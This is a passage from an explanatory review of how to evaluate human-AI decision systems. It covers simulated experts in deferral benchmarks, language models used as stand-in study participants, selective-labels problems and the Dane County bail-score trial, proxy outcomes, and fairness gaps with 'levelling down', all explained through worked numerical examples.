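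PecMan's averages are also below the expert's own score in all three columns, so they do not show complementarity. This is unsurprising when the models decide many of the cases. PecMan did outperform the expert when the expert saw every case and PecMan merged the expert's answers with the models', but some of that gain could come from how AUC treats ties. An expert who answers only yes or no gives many pairs of patients the same answer, and AUC counts each tie as half right. If a model with an AUC of 87% breaks the ties for an expert who is right 95% of the time, the AUC rises from 95% to 98.5%, even though every yes and no stays the same.

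PecMan also had the best scores on a version of the AUC that penalises differences between groups. On skin lesions it scored 97.2, against 95.6 for FairDi and 90.5 for the ordinary model. But the rule for simulating the expert helps PecMan here too. On skin lesions and chest X-rays, the simulated expert has the same error rate for both groups, so a system will tend to look fairer if it hands over more cases. On mammograms, where the expert is six points less accurate for younger women, the fairness penalty lowers PecMan's score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 on skin lesions. Real doctors might be more or less even-handed than the simulated expert, and FairHAI's results cannot show which.

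The researchers also prove that choosing the right decision-maker for each image can lower each group's error rate. They present this as proof that such choices reduce disparities between groups, but the gap can still grow, as it did in the earlier two-group example when only group A's hard cases went to the reviewer.

The researchers call the simulated expert a simplification for comparing methods and warn that its random flips are not a claim about how clinicians make mistakes. They also note that training PecMan requires patients' group labels, that more groups would mean more classifiers to maintain, and that dividing patients into two groups ignores combinations such as age and sex.

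### What random errors make possible

Suppose that on the same 10,000 cases, a model makes 500 errors and an expert makes 200. A perfect router would always pick whichever was right, so the joint system would fail only when both were wrong. It could make anywhere from 0 to 200 errors, depending on how many of the expert's errors fall on cases the model also gets wrong.

| Share of expert's errors that the model also gets wrong | Cases both get wrong | Highest possible accuracy |
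|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 10 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 100 | 99.0% |
| 100% | 200 | 98.0% |

The joint system could eliminate nearly all mistakes if the expert's errors were independent of the model's. But if every expert error falls on a case that the model also gets wrong, even a perfect router cannot improve on the expert alone. Random flips produce something close to the independent case in the first row, because 95% of them land on cases that the model gets right.

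Random errors by a simulated expert also make an imperfect router look better, and every real router is imperfect. Suppose 9,000 of the cases are easy and 1,000 are hard, and two experts are each right 98% of the time.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 99% | 59% | 95% |
| Expert with random errors | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Expert who struggles with hard cases | 99.5% | 84.5% | 98% |
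| Model on easy cases, random-error expert on hard ones | 99% | 98% | 98.9% |
| Model on easy cases, struggling expert on hard ones | 99% | 84.5% | 97.6% |

The joint system with the random-error expert is more accurate than either the model or the expert alone, but with the struggling expert it is less accurate than the expert alone. The struggling expert is better than the model on both easy and hard cases, so giving the expert every case is more accurate than splitting them by difficulty. A benchmark that used only the random-error expert would therefore show complementarity that a hospital with the struggling expert would not get.

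Simulating an expert with random errors also removes the problem that learning to defer was invented to solve. Such an expert is equally accurate on every case, so there are no strengths or weaknesses for the model to learn.

Real experts differ from a randomly altered answer key in other ways. A dermatologist who trained mostly on pale skin may miss more cancers on dark skin. The altered answer key is right 98% of the time even on images that show no sign of the disease, which no doctor could manage from the image alone. But a doctor may know something that is not in the image, such as that a mole has grown since last year. Doctors also get tired, learn from feedback, and may lose practice on the cases a model takes over.

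Most importantly for studies of advice, a simulation that keeps the expert's answers fixed cannot show what happens when people change their answers after seeing a model's. Suppose the 98% expert and the 95% model make independent errors, and the expert switches to the model's answer as often as people did in Berger and colleagues' datasets (34% of the time when the model was right and 20% when it was wrong). In 10,000 cases, the expert would correct about 65 mistakes but make 98 new ones, so the expert's accuracy would fall from 98% to 97.7%.

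### Richer simulated experts

FiFAR, the fraud-detection dataset from Alves and colleagues, is a serious attempt to do better. It contains a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, generated from real ones, and 50 simulated analysts who decide whether to accept or decline them. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the application:

- chance of declining an honest application = σ(b₀ − αz)
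- chance of accepting a fraudulent one = σ(b₁ + αz)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and *z* is a weighted sum of the application's features and the fraud model's score. The constants b₀ and b₁ set the analyst's usual error rates, and α controls how much the errors vary between applications.

Suppose b₀ is −3, b₁ is 0 and α is 1. When *z* is 0, the analyst declines 4.7% of honest applications and accepts 50% of fraudulent ones. When *z* is −1, the analyst is more suspicious, declining 11.9% of honest applications and accepting 26.9% of fraudulent ones. The programmers can make an analyst suspicious of older applicants or inclined to follow the model by choosing the weights in *z*.

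The researchers simulated four kinds of analyst. Standard analysts use about a dozen features and are about as unfair to older applicants as the model. Of the other three kinds, one follows the model closely, one uses fewer features, and one wrongly declines older applicants more often. The researchers compared two ways of assigning the cases that the model referred to analysts. One assigned them at random, and the other used a second model to predict which analyst would make the least costly errors.

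The table shows the results when analysts could review up to half of each batch of 5,000 applications. A missed fraud costs about 19 times as much as a wrongly declined application. The fairness ratio divides the lower of the two age groups' false positive rates by the higher, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

| Analysts | Random: cost | Random: fairness ratio | Predicted: cost | Predicted: fairness ratio |
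|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 731 | 0.31 | 777 | 0.35 |
| Follow the model | 814 | 0.39 | 784 | 0.36 |
| Use few features | 764 | 0.29 | 737 | 0.34 |
| Biased against older applicants | 712 | 0.20 | 682 | 0.24 |

The model alone had a cost of 918 and a fairness ratio of 0.33. Every team reduced the cost. Random assignment reduced it more with the standard simulated analysts, and predicted assignment reduced it more with the other three kinds. With standard analysts, fairness got slightly worse under random assignment and slightly better under predicted assignment. The biased analysts had the lowest costs and the worst fairness, but this trade-off comes from the programmers' settings, not from observing real fraud analysts.

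A more elaborate simulated expert makes a tougher test, but it does not show that the result holds for real people. Alves and colleagues say that their simulated analysts cannot replace real ones, that researchers should use real decisions where they have them, and that their formula may exaggerate bias. If the formula ties errors to a feature more common among older applicants, a simulated analyst can become biased by age without anyone intending it.

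*HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) simulates how people respond to advice, a step that FairHAI leaves out. It generates users of varying expertise who accept or override an AI's recommendations in healthcare, cybersecurity and other settings. These simulated users can show when people should override an AI only if they make that decision in a similar way to real people.

One remedy is to fit the simulation to real decisions. Hemmer and colleagues did this for a radiologist who had checked 2,350 chest X-rays for one kind of lung abnormality. They trained a model on a few of the radiologist's answers to predict whether the radiologist would be right about each remaining image, then used the predictions to fill in the missing answers. With only 12 real answers, the deferral systems were about 99% as accurate as with the full set.

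The model's score for predicting when this radiologist would be right or wrong was 92.3 with eight real answers and 92.0 with 500. It may have learned little about the radiologist's particular strengths, because always predicting "right" would score about 92 for a radiologist who is right nine times in ten.

Hemmer and colleagues also checked whether the invented answers widened gaps in accuracy between patients, and reported no systematic effect. That holds for gender, where the gap shrank with two deferral methods and grew slightly with the third, but the gap between age groups grew with all three, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. The age result is not reassuring, though it could be due to chance because the test set had only about 470 images for five age groups.

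To predict how radiologists will react to a model's advice, researchers need records of the same radiologists working with and without it, not just data on when they are right. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) provides such records for 227 radiologists and 324 cases. A second model fitted to these records could estimate when radiologists change their minds, and researchers could test it on radiologists left out of the fitting. They would still need new data for a different tool or display, because either could change how much radiologists rely on the advice.

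### Language models as participants

A language model can respond to a whole study, including its instructions, advice and explanations. Researchers usually give it a description of a person, such as their age, job and education, and ask how that person would respond. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well the answers match those of real people. In the largest test it cites, Cui and colleagues reran 156 published experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. If one model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that people show the effect.

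Simulated participants are particularly unreliable for studying fairness. In the same test, the share of effects reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for sensitive topics such as race and gender. Hullman and colleagues also point out that small errors can badly distort a comparison if they differ between groups. Suppose simulated judges follow a risk score three percentage points too often for Black defendants and three points too rarely for white defendants. If the groups were the same size, the judges' average reliance would be correct, but the gap between the groups would be off by six points.

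They therefore argue that resemblance in one study cannot justify replacing people in another. A researcher would have to show that the model was not trained on the study materials and that its errors would not affect the quantity being estimated. The second is nearly impossible to show without the human data that the simulation was meant to replace.

In October 2026, Wang and Hu, in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether language models could reproduce how much people rely on AI. They repeated an experiment called Rel-A.I., which had shown 50 people the opening words of an AI's answer and asked whether they would use the full answer or look it up themselves. The wording was confident, moderate or hesitant, and the 90 questions came from five subjects, so there were 15 human reliance rates to match. These are the rates for college mathematics:

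| | Confident | Moderate | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 58.5% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 5.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Phi 3.5 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% |

People relied on confident answers and distrusted hesitant ones. Two of these small models almost never relied on the AI, and the third nearly always did. Wang and Hu also tried larger models, using the probability each model assigned to relying on the answer. The closest, Mistral Small, was off by an average of 22.5 points. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu calculated that a repeat with new people would be off by about 3.5.

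Qwen 72B, the largest model, put the 15 conditions in nearly the same order as people did, but its rates were off by an average of 30.9 points. It also exaggerated some differences. With confident wording, for example, people relied on answers about mathematics 6.8 points more often than on answers about law, whereas Qwen 72B did so 53.6 points more often. A model like this might help researchers choose which wording to test first, but not estimate how much the wording matters.

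The comparison has some weaknesses. The original experimenters did not release individual choices or the wording used with each question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. The language models date from 2024. Today's models are far more capable and might imitate people better, although greater skill at a task does not necessarily help a model imitate people who do it badly.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, usually a search engine or a health website.

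Given the full scenarios, the language models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the study with GPT-4o playing the patients in 300 conversations. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and should describe its symptoms in simple language. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time. A developer who tested a chatbot only on these simulated patients would have greatly overestimated how much it helps the public.

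The simulated patients also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 2 to 3 points better at choosing care, and no better at naming conditions. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care.

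In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. The simulation may have missed these problems because GPT-4o had the whole scenario in its prompt and was probably better at passing on the details and recognising a good suggestion.

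Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found something similar in a smaller study. Participants edited AI-written summaries for a particular audience, and the system was meant to learn their preferences. With GPT-4o as the participant, both learning methods took only one round to beat a system that learned nothing. With 30 people, only one method improved over time, and everyone using it seemed to be just cutting sentences, which suggested fatigue.

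The researchers had already excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished, 18 because they took less than five minutes, too little time to read the material, and 16 because they left the first summary unchanged. Excluding them is defensible in a study of writing preferences, but a study of human oversight would need to keep people who rush or accept whatever the AI gives them, because a hospital or court may employ people who do the same.

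### Useful simulations

Simulated experts are useful for testing whether a method works as intended. If developers simulate an analyst who is bad at judging older applicants' files, a deferral system should learn to send those files to someone else. If it doesn't, the developers have found a fault with little effort and before it could harm anyone. They can also test situations that would be hard to arrange with real staff. Alves and colleagues, for instance, ran 300 scenarios with different workloads, absences and teams.

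A benchmark such as FairHAI would be more informative if it varied its assumptions in the same way. Researchers could keep the expert 98% accurate while moving more of its errors onto cases the model gets wrong, or onto one group of patients. A method would be a good candidate for a trial with doctors if it beat the model alone under all of these conditions, but not if it did so only when errors were random.

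Language models can help find mistakes in a study's design. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs a draft study on 50 simulated participants and searches their reasoning for signs that they understood a question in different ways. One survey asked how often people had come across content made with AI. Someone who knows little about AI might answer "rarely" because they cannot recognise such content, even if they see it every day. The simulated answers need not match real ones to be useful, since they can still reveal that a question has two meanings. When 12 researchers tried the tool on their own studies, it often found problems that they had otherwise discovered only through pilots or interviews with people.

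Researchers can also combine a small human sample with a larger simulated one, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. A simple version adds the average difference between human and simulated answers, measured on cases that have both, to the average simulated answer. Suppose 200 clinicians accept a model's advice 50% of the time, and a language model predicts 60% for the same clinicians and cases. The prediction is 10 points too high, so if the language model predicts 64% for 5,000 similar cases, subtracting 10 points gives a calibrated estimate of 54%.

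The savings can be small. If the language model predicts 80% of the clinicians' individual choices correctly, this estimate is about as precise as one from 250 clinicians with no simulation. If it predicts only 70% correctly, the estimate is less precise than one from the 200 clinicians' answers alone, unless the method gives the simulated answers less weight. The clinicians' cases must also be a random sample of the kind of case the simulation covers. To measure a fairness gap, researchers need enough human decisions about each group to correct its estimate separately, because applying the same correction to every group would leave any error in the simulated gap.

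## Comparing decision-makers when outcomes are missing

Records of real decisions avoid the faults of simulated people, but they often lack the outcomes needed to score the decision-makers. The court eventually learns whether police rearrest a defendant the judge released, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done on release. Similarly, only people who get a loan can repay it or default. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes how human decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, so those cases are not a random sample.

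A bail court can count its false negatives, the released people whom police arrest again, but not its false positives, the detained people who would not have been rearrested. A judge's full error rate is therefore unknown, however good the records are. The model's error rate is unknown too, because the judge detained some of the people it would release.

### Scoring only the people released

Testing the model only on released defendants can give badly wrong results if the judge sees information that is missing from the data. Suppose 200 defendants have the same age and criminal record, so a model cannot tell them apart. The judge reads the police reports, finds that 100 of them threatened a witness, and detains those 100. Police later rearrest 10 of the 100 who were released. If the judge had also released the other 100, police would have rearrested 50 of them.

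A model trained on the released defendants gives all 200 a 10% risk, and a test on other released defendants confirms that figure. But if the court let the model decide, it would release all 200, and 60 of them (30%) would be rearrested. The 10% rate was low because of the judge's choices, but in the test it counts in the model's favor. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that missing outcomes distort training as well as testing. Green and Chen's pretrial model could have this fault, because it was trained only on released defendants.

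The judge's extra information might also be worthless. If the judge had detained 100 people for looking scruffy, and scruffiness has nothing to do with reoffending, the 10% forecast would be right for all 200 defendants. The records of released defendants look the same whether or not the judge's information is useful, so collecting more of them would not show which is true.

### Lenient and strict judges

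One solution relies on some judges releasing more people than others. If a court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 out of 1,000, and police rearrest 180 of them. A strict judge releases 800 out of 1,000, and police rearrest 150. Researchers can use the model to pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900. If police had rearrested 55 of those 100, detaining all 100 would leave 800 people released and 125 rearrests. That is 25 fewer rearrests than under the strict judge, with the same number of people in jail. Every outcome in this calculation is known because the lenient judge released all 900 people the model chose from.

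Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison, and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied it to bail in New York City. They estimated that using predicted risk to decide whom to release could cut crime by up to about a quarter without detaining more people.

The comparison depends on judges receiving similar defendants, and it can test only models that release no more people than the most lenient judge. A bigger problem for evaluating a model alone is that the calculation keeps in jail the 100 people the lenient judge detained. If the judge detained them because of threats described in the police reports, a model without those reports might have released many of them. The 125 rearrests are therefore the combined result of the lenient judge and the model. Treating them as the model's own result assumes that the judge's private information added little.

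Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used related methods to study judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Their data come from a US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which separates skill from leniency. In this comparison, a judge who is only more lenient than the algorithm will do as well as it does, while a judge who is worse at identifying risky defendants will do worse at any release rate.

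When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of those judges chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues suggest that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and overreacted less to very salient events. This difference between judges is strong evidence against giving them all the same freedom to override. It also shows that a few people do find what Meehl called "broken legs", rare facts that justify departing from a statistical prediction.

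### Randomising who sees the score

Comparisons between judges rely on assumptions about how courts assign cases and how judges differ. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid most of these assumptions by randomising whether the judge sees the model's recommendation. They can then measure the difference in error rate between the human alone and the joint system, but not either error rate itself.

To see how, take a large group of defendants and let

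- *a* be the share whom the judge releases and police rearrest
- *b* be the share whom the judge releases and police do not rearrest
- *s* be the share who would stay out of trouble if released, including those whom the judge detains

The judge makes two kinds of error. The false negatives are *a*. The false positives are the people who would have stayed out of trouble but whom the judge did not release, or *s* − *b*. The total is

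errors = a + s − b

The court knows *a* and *b* but not *s*. However, *s* describes the defendants, not the judge's decisions, and randomisation makes the defendants in the two groups alike. So *s* is the same in both groups, apart from chance, and it cancels when we subtract:

errors with score − errors without score = (a₁ − b₁) − (a₀ − b₀)

Here the subscript 1 marks the cases with the score and 0 the cases without it. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases.

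| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 680 |
| Released and rearrested | 140 | 130 |
| Released and not rearrested | 560 | 550 |
| Rearrested minus not rearrested | −420 | −420 |

The last row is the same for both groups, so the score made no difference to accuracy. The number of people who would stay out of trouble could be from 560 to 860. If it is 750, the judge makes 140 + 190 = 330 errors without the score and 130 + 200 = 330 with it. If it is 800, the judge makes 380 errors in both cases.

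A court that looked only at rearrests would think the score had helped, since they fell from 140 to 130, and from 20% of those released to 19%. But the judge also released 10 fewer people who would have caused no trouble. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each error is. If wrongly detaining someone is *ℓ* times as bad as releasing someone who is then rearrested, the change in total harm is

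(a₁ − a₀) − ℓ(b₁ − b₀)

For these 1,000 cases, using the score changes the total loss by −10 + 10ℓ, where ℓ is how bad a wrongful detention is relative to a rearrest. The score reduces the loss if a wrongful detention is half as bad as a rearrest, and increases it if a wrongful detention is twice as bad.

### Why the model alone gets a range

The subtraction works for any two groups with randomly assigned ways of deciding. A third group in which the model decided would therefore give an exact figure for the model alone, but few courts would allow that. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this difficulty of testing unproven systems where we currently trust only people to decide.

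The existing data still say something about the model, because anyone can work out what it would have recommended. Here is how often the Dane County bail formula and the judge agreed in the 943 cases where the judge did not see its recommendation:

| | Formula: signature bond | Formula: cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge: cash bail | 89 | 149 |

When the judge and the formula agreed, they were both right or both wrong, so only the 284 disagreements matter for comparing them. In 195 of these, the judge granted a signature bond to someone who would have been denied one under the formula, and the court later learned what that person did. In the other 89, the judge required cash from someone who would have been released without it under the formula, so nobody knows how that person would have behaved on a signature bond.

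Suppose police rearrested 65 of the 195 and did not rearrest the other 130. The judge would then have made 65 more correct decisions than the formula on these cases. Once the other 89 are counted, the formula would finish 24 ahead if none of them would have committed new crimes, and the judge would finish 154 ahead if all of them would have. The judge's advantage in accuracy would therefore be between −2.5 and 16.3 percentage points.

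The data can support a much firmer conclusion about false positives. In this example, the formula would have required cash unnecessarily from 130 people whom the judge let go. The judge could have made the same mistake with at most 89 people whom the formula would have let go. The formula therefore has at least 41 more false positives, whatever the missing outcomes are.

Randomisation also narrows the range of possible scores for the formula. When the judge saw the recommendation, they set cash bail against the formula's advice less often (in 70 of 948 cases), so fewer of the outcomes needed to score the formula were missing.

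### What happened in Dane County

In Dane County, a clerk numbered cases in order of arrival. Staff gave the judge a printout with the arrested person's risk scores, criminal history and a recommendation only if the number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and ties to the area. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the analysis of errors uses 1,891 cases from the first year.

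Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, published counts from an early version of these data, which are enough to do the subtraction:

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 | 503 |
| New crime minus no new crime | −283 | −301 |
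| As a share of cases | −30.0% | −31.8% |

The judge's error rate seems to have been just under two percentage points lower with the score, but the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the difference could easily be chance. The same calculation gives slightly more errors with the score for missed court dates and for violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated data and adjusted for differences between cases, and they also found no significant change for any of the three outcomes. The judge agreed with the formula 5.6 points more often after seeing the printout, but this did not make decisions measurably more accurate.

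The formula alone produced more false positives than the judge. For new crime in general, though, the paper's claim that the formula is "less accurate" overall is too strong. The judge alone is clearly better only if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the missing outcomes make it impossible to tell which is better. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

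Some of the formula's false positives also come from its designers' choice of threshold. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A formula with the same scores but a higher threshold would demand cash from fewer people and might compare much better. Angelova and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges at equal release rates, which may partly explain why that algorithm beats most judges while the formula does badly here.

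Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. They gave it the same facts that the formula uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It was also harsher than the judge, with many more false positives overall and in every subgroup. This is weak evidence about how well a good supervised baseline could do, because Llama 3 is far behind current models and nobody had trained it on the outcomes of bail cases. The method is still useful because researchers can run a newer model on the same public data and compute its range without another trial.

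They then looked for a rule to decide when the judge should see the recommendation. Under the best simple rule they found, the judge would see it only for people with a violence warning and fairly high risk scores for both missing court and committing a new crime. This would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the whole trial. In some cases, the printout changed decisions more clearly than the first year's averages suggest. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond with the printout and 58% without it. But among all people in the trial, 28% committed a new crime in cases with the printout and 27% in cases without it, and the printout did not significantly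 change missed court dates, violent crime or days in jail.

### Results by race and gender

The trial gives little sign that the score made decisions more or less fair by race. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors for white or non-white people, and Griffin and colleagues found no significant change in any of their measures of racial fairness. The early counts show how often the judge granted a signature bond to each group:

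| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| White | 76.6% | 75.0% |
| Women | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Men | 73.6% | 71.8% |

The gap between white and non-white people shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3, while the gap between women and men grew from 5.5 points to 12. Both changes are small enough to be chance. Imai and colleagues treat the second as suggestive because, in their more detailed analysis, the judge seemed more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards risky men when given the score. The table shows only who got a signature bond, not whether the decisions were right.

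The formula alone would have required cash unnecessarily from more non-white people than the judge did, and its overall error rate for them was higher. For white people, the comparison of overall error rates was unclear. The effects in the two groups could still be similar in size, so these results do not establish that replacing the judge would widen the racial gap.

### One commissioner and a public score

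The trial's biggest limit is that it mostly tested one person. Court commissioners hear these cases in Dane County, and a single commissioner heard the overwhelming majority of them, according to Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. More cases would make the estimate for this commissioner more precise, but would provide little evidence about how other officials would respond. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, only one judge in ten beat the algorithm, so the result of a one-judge trial there would have depended on which judge was tested.

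The commissioner called the system "the best tool I have" and told the researchers that a finding of no effect would be astonishing. So a court cannot rely on a user's impression to learn whether a score improves decisions.

The commissioner also reported getting better at guessing the score in cases without a printout. If those guesses were good, the commissioner partly had the score's information in those cases too, and the trial would understate any effect. Both analyses of errors use only each person's first case in the study. This prevents one arrest from affecting the decision on the same person's next arrest, but it does not prevent the commissioner from learning. Imai and colleagues looked for signs that one case affected another and reported evidence against it.

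Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that showing the score in only half of the cases may change how a judge uses it. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who often has no score may learn to ignore it. In one of their models, the judge follows the score's recommendation only if a large enough share of past cases came with a score. If the threshold is 60%, a trial that shows the score in half of the cases will find no effect, because the judge ignores it, but the same judge would always follow it if every case came with one. They also model judges who respond less after seeing too many high-risk warnings or too many mistakes.

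These judges are hypothetical, and the real commissioner did not ignore the score. The objection is still sound, because a county that adopts a score will normally use it in every case. A better trial would recruit many judges and vary how often each one sees the score. Researchers could then check whether judges who see it more often also follow it more readily.

The score may also have affected defendants in ways other than through the bail decision. The cancellation argument holds only if *s* is the same in both groups, so seeing the score must not change how people behave after release. In Dane County, lawyers and the commissioner discussed the scores in open court. More importantly, the office that supervises released people used the recommended supervision level when there was one, and its own judgment otherwise.

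Suppose, in the earlier example, that the judge makes identical decisions in both groups, but closer supervision prevents 10 of the 140 rearrests in the group with the score. The counts become 130 rearrested and 570 not, and the difference falls from −420 to −440. The calculation would then show 20 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with the score, even though the decisions were the same. The effect in Dane County could have gone in either direction, and nobody has measured it.

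Finally, correctly predicting that someone will commit a crime does not necessarily prevent it. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would also commit one after paying bail. In the early data, 110 of the 481 people given cash bail committed a new crime before their case ended. Griffin and colleagues estimate that a stricter bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of people arrested in the county. If that is right, even a perfect forecaster could not have reduced crime much by setting bail. They also suspect that the score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones, since rates of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score.

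### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

Even complete outcome data can measure the wrong thing. The Dane County trial counts arrests and citations for new crimes, which are a proxy for what the court wants to know, whether the person committed a new crime. Randomisation does not remove this problem. The subtraction gives the difference in errors at predicting arrests, which may not equal the difference for crimes.

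In the worked example, the score did not change accuracy when the outcome was rearrest. Suppose that police catch half of the people who commit crimes, with no bias towards any group. The 140 rearrests without the score then correspond to 280 people who committed crimes, and the 130 with the score correspond to 260.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, committed a crime | 280 | 260 |
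| Released, committed no crime | 420 | 420 |
| Crime minus no crime | −140 | −160 |

When errors are measured by crimes, the score prevents 20 errors per 1,000 cases. All 20 extra people the judge detained would have committed crimes, but police would have caught only half of them, so half of those detentions look like mistakes when measured by arrests.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives an example of a proxy in medicine: using the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needs. Little is spent on someone who is very ill but cannot get to a doctor, so a model can predict cost very accurately and still fail to identify the people in most need.

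Data on the proxy alone cannot show how misleading it is. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that researchers cannot use ordinary records to distinguish a real difference between groups from a difference in how people recorded the outcome. It suggests checking the result against other outcomes or examining a subset of the records more closely. For bail, missed court dates are a natural second outcome, but those records are imperfect too. In the early Dane County data, 29% of the 1,891 cases had a recorded missed date, compared with 18% in the updated data.

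### Testing deferral on real decisions

Deferral also causes missing data, because the records usually show only one decision for each case, either the model's or the person's. The solution is to estimate what would have happened if each had decided the other's cases.

Sometimes this is easy. Suppose the outcome appears whoever decides, as when later tests show whether a patient had cancer, and the system saves the model's prediction even for cases it passes on. The joint system and the model alone then differ only on the deferred cases:

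J − M = share deferred × (person's accuracy on deferred cases − model's accuracy on them)

For the reliable reviewer in the earlier two-group example, this gives 0.20 × (85 − 60) = 5 points. To compare the joint system with the human alone, a hospital also needs human judgments on the cases the model kept. It could get these by sending a random sample of those cases to staff.

If nobody saved the model's predictions on deferred cases, an evaluator can still compare people with the model near the deferral cutoff, using what economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a system defers whenever the model's confidence is below 80%. Cases at 79% and 81% should be nearly alike, but a person decides the first and the model decides the second. If people are right on 86% of cases just below the cutoff, and the model is right on 80% of those just above it, then deferral adds about six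 percentage points to accuracy for cases near the cutoff.

The estimate assumes that nothing else changes at the 80% confidence cutoff. If the hospital also gives every deferred patient a second scan, the six-point difference includes the scan's effect. The estimate also covers only cases near the cutoff, so it cannot show whether people help with the hardest cases, where the model's confidence might be 55%.

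The selective labels problem returns in bail decisions, because saving the model's prediction does not reveal how a detained person would have behaved on release. The formula for J − M therefore cannot be used directly. A court could instead let the model decide a random half of the cases the model would normally defer to a judge, and compare rearrests and non-rearrests among the people released in each half. The unknown share of safe defendants would cancel as before, and the court could estimate how much the judge adds to the model, with only chance error. If the law requires a judge to decide every deferred case, the court can only find a range for how much the judge adds.

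## Measuring a fairness gap in joint decisions

Human reviewers can create a gap between two groups even when the model makes errors equally often in both. Suppose a model flags 80% of the sick patients in both group A and group B. Doctors then dismiss 5% of these correct flags for group A and 15% for group B, perhaps because they find group B's symptoms less convincing. The clinic catches 76% of the sick patients in group A and 68% in group B, and checking only the model's scores would miss this eight-point gap. Doctors could also narrow a gap that the model has. Because the final decision affects patients, evaluators should measure the gap there, and also measure it for the model alone on the same cases to see what the doctors changed.

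### Levelling down

A smaller gap is not always good news. Suppose a model alone is right about 90% of group A and 80% of group B, and the groups are the same size. Three teams of reviewers each narrow the gap:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Reviewers correct errors about group B | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Reviewers add errors about group A | 82% | 80% | 2 points |
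| Reviewers add errors about both groups | 80% | 79% | 1 point |

Of the three teams, only the reviewers who correct errors about group B help anyone, but they also leave the widest gap. Ranking the teams by gap alone would therefore reverse the correct order.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" to mean narrowing a gap by making the better-off group, or every group, worse off. In their example, a screening system misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can catch more by moving borderline Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", but this also causes some false alarms. If a gap remains once more false alarms would do too much harm, the developers can close it only by moving borderline white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". They would then miss more cancers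 in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

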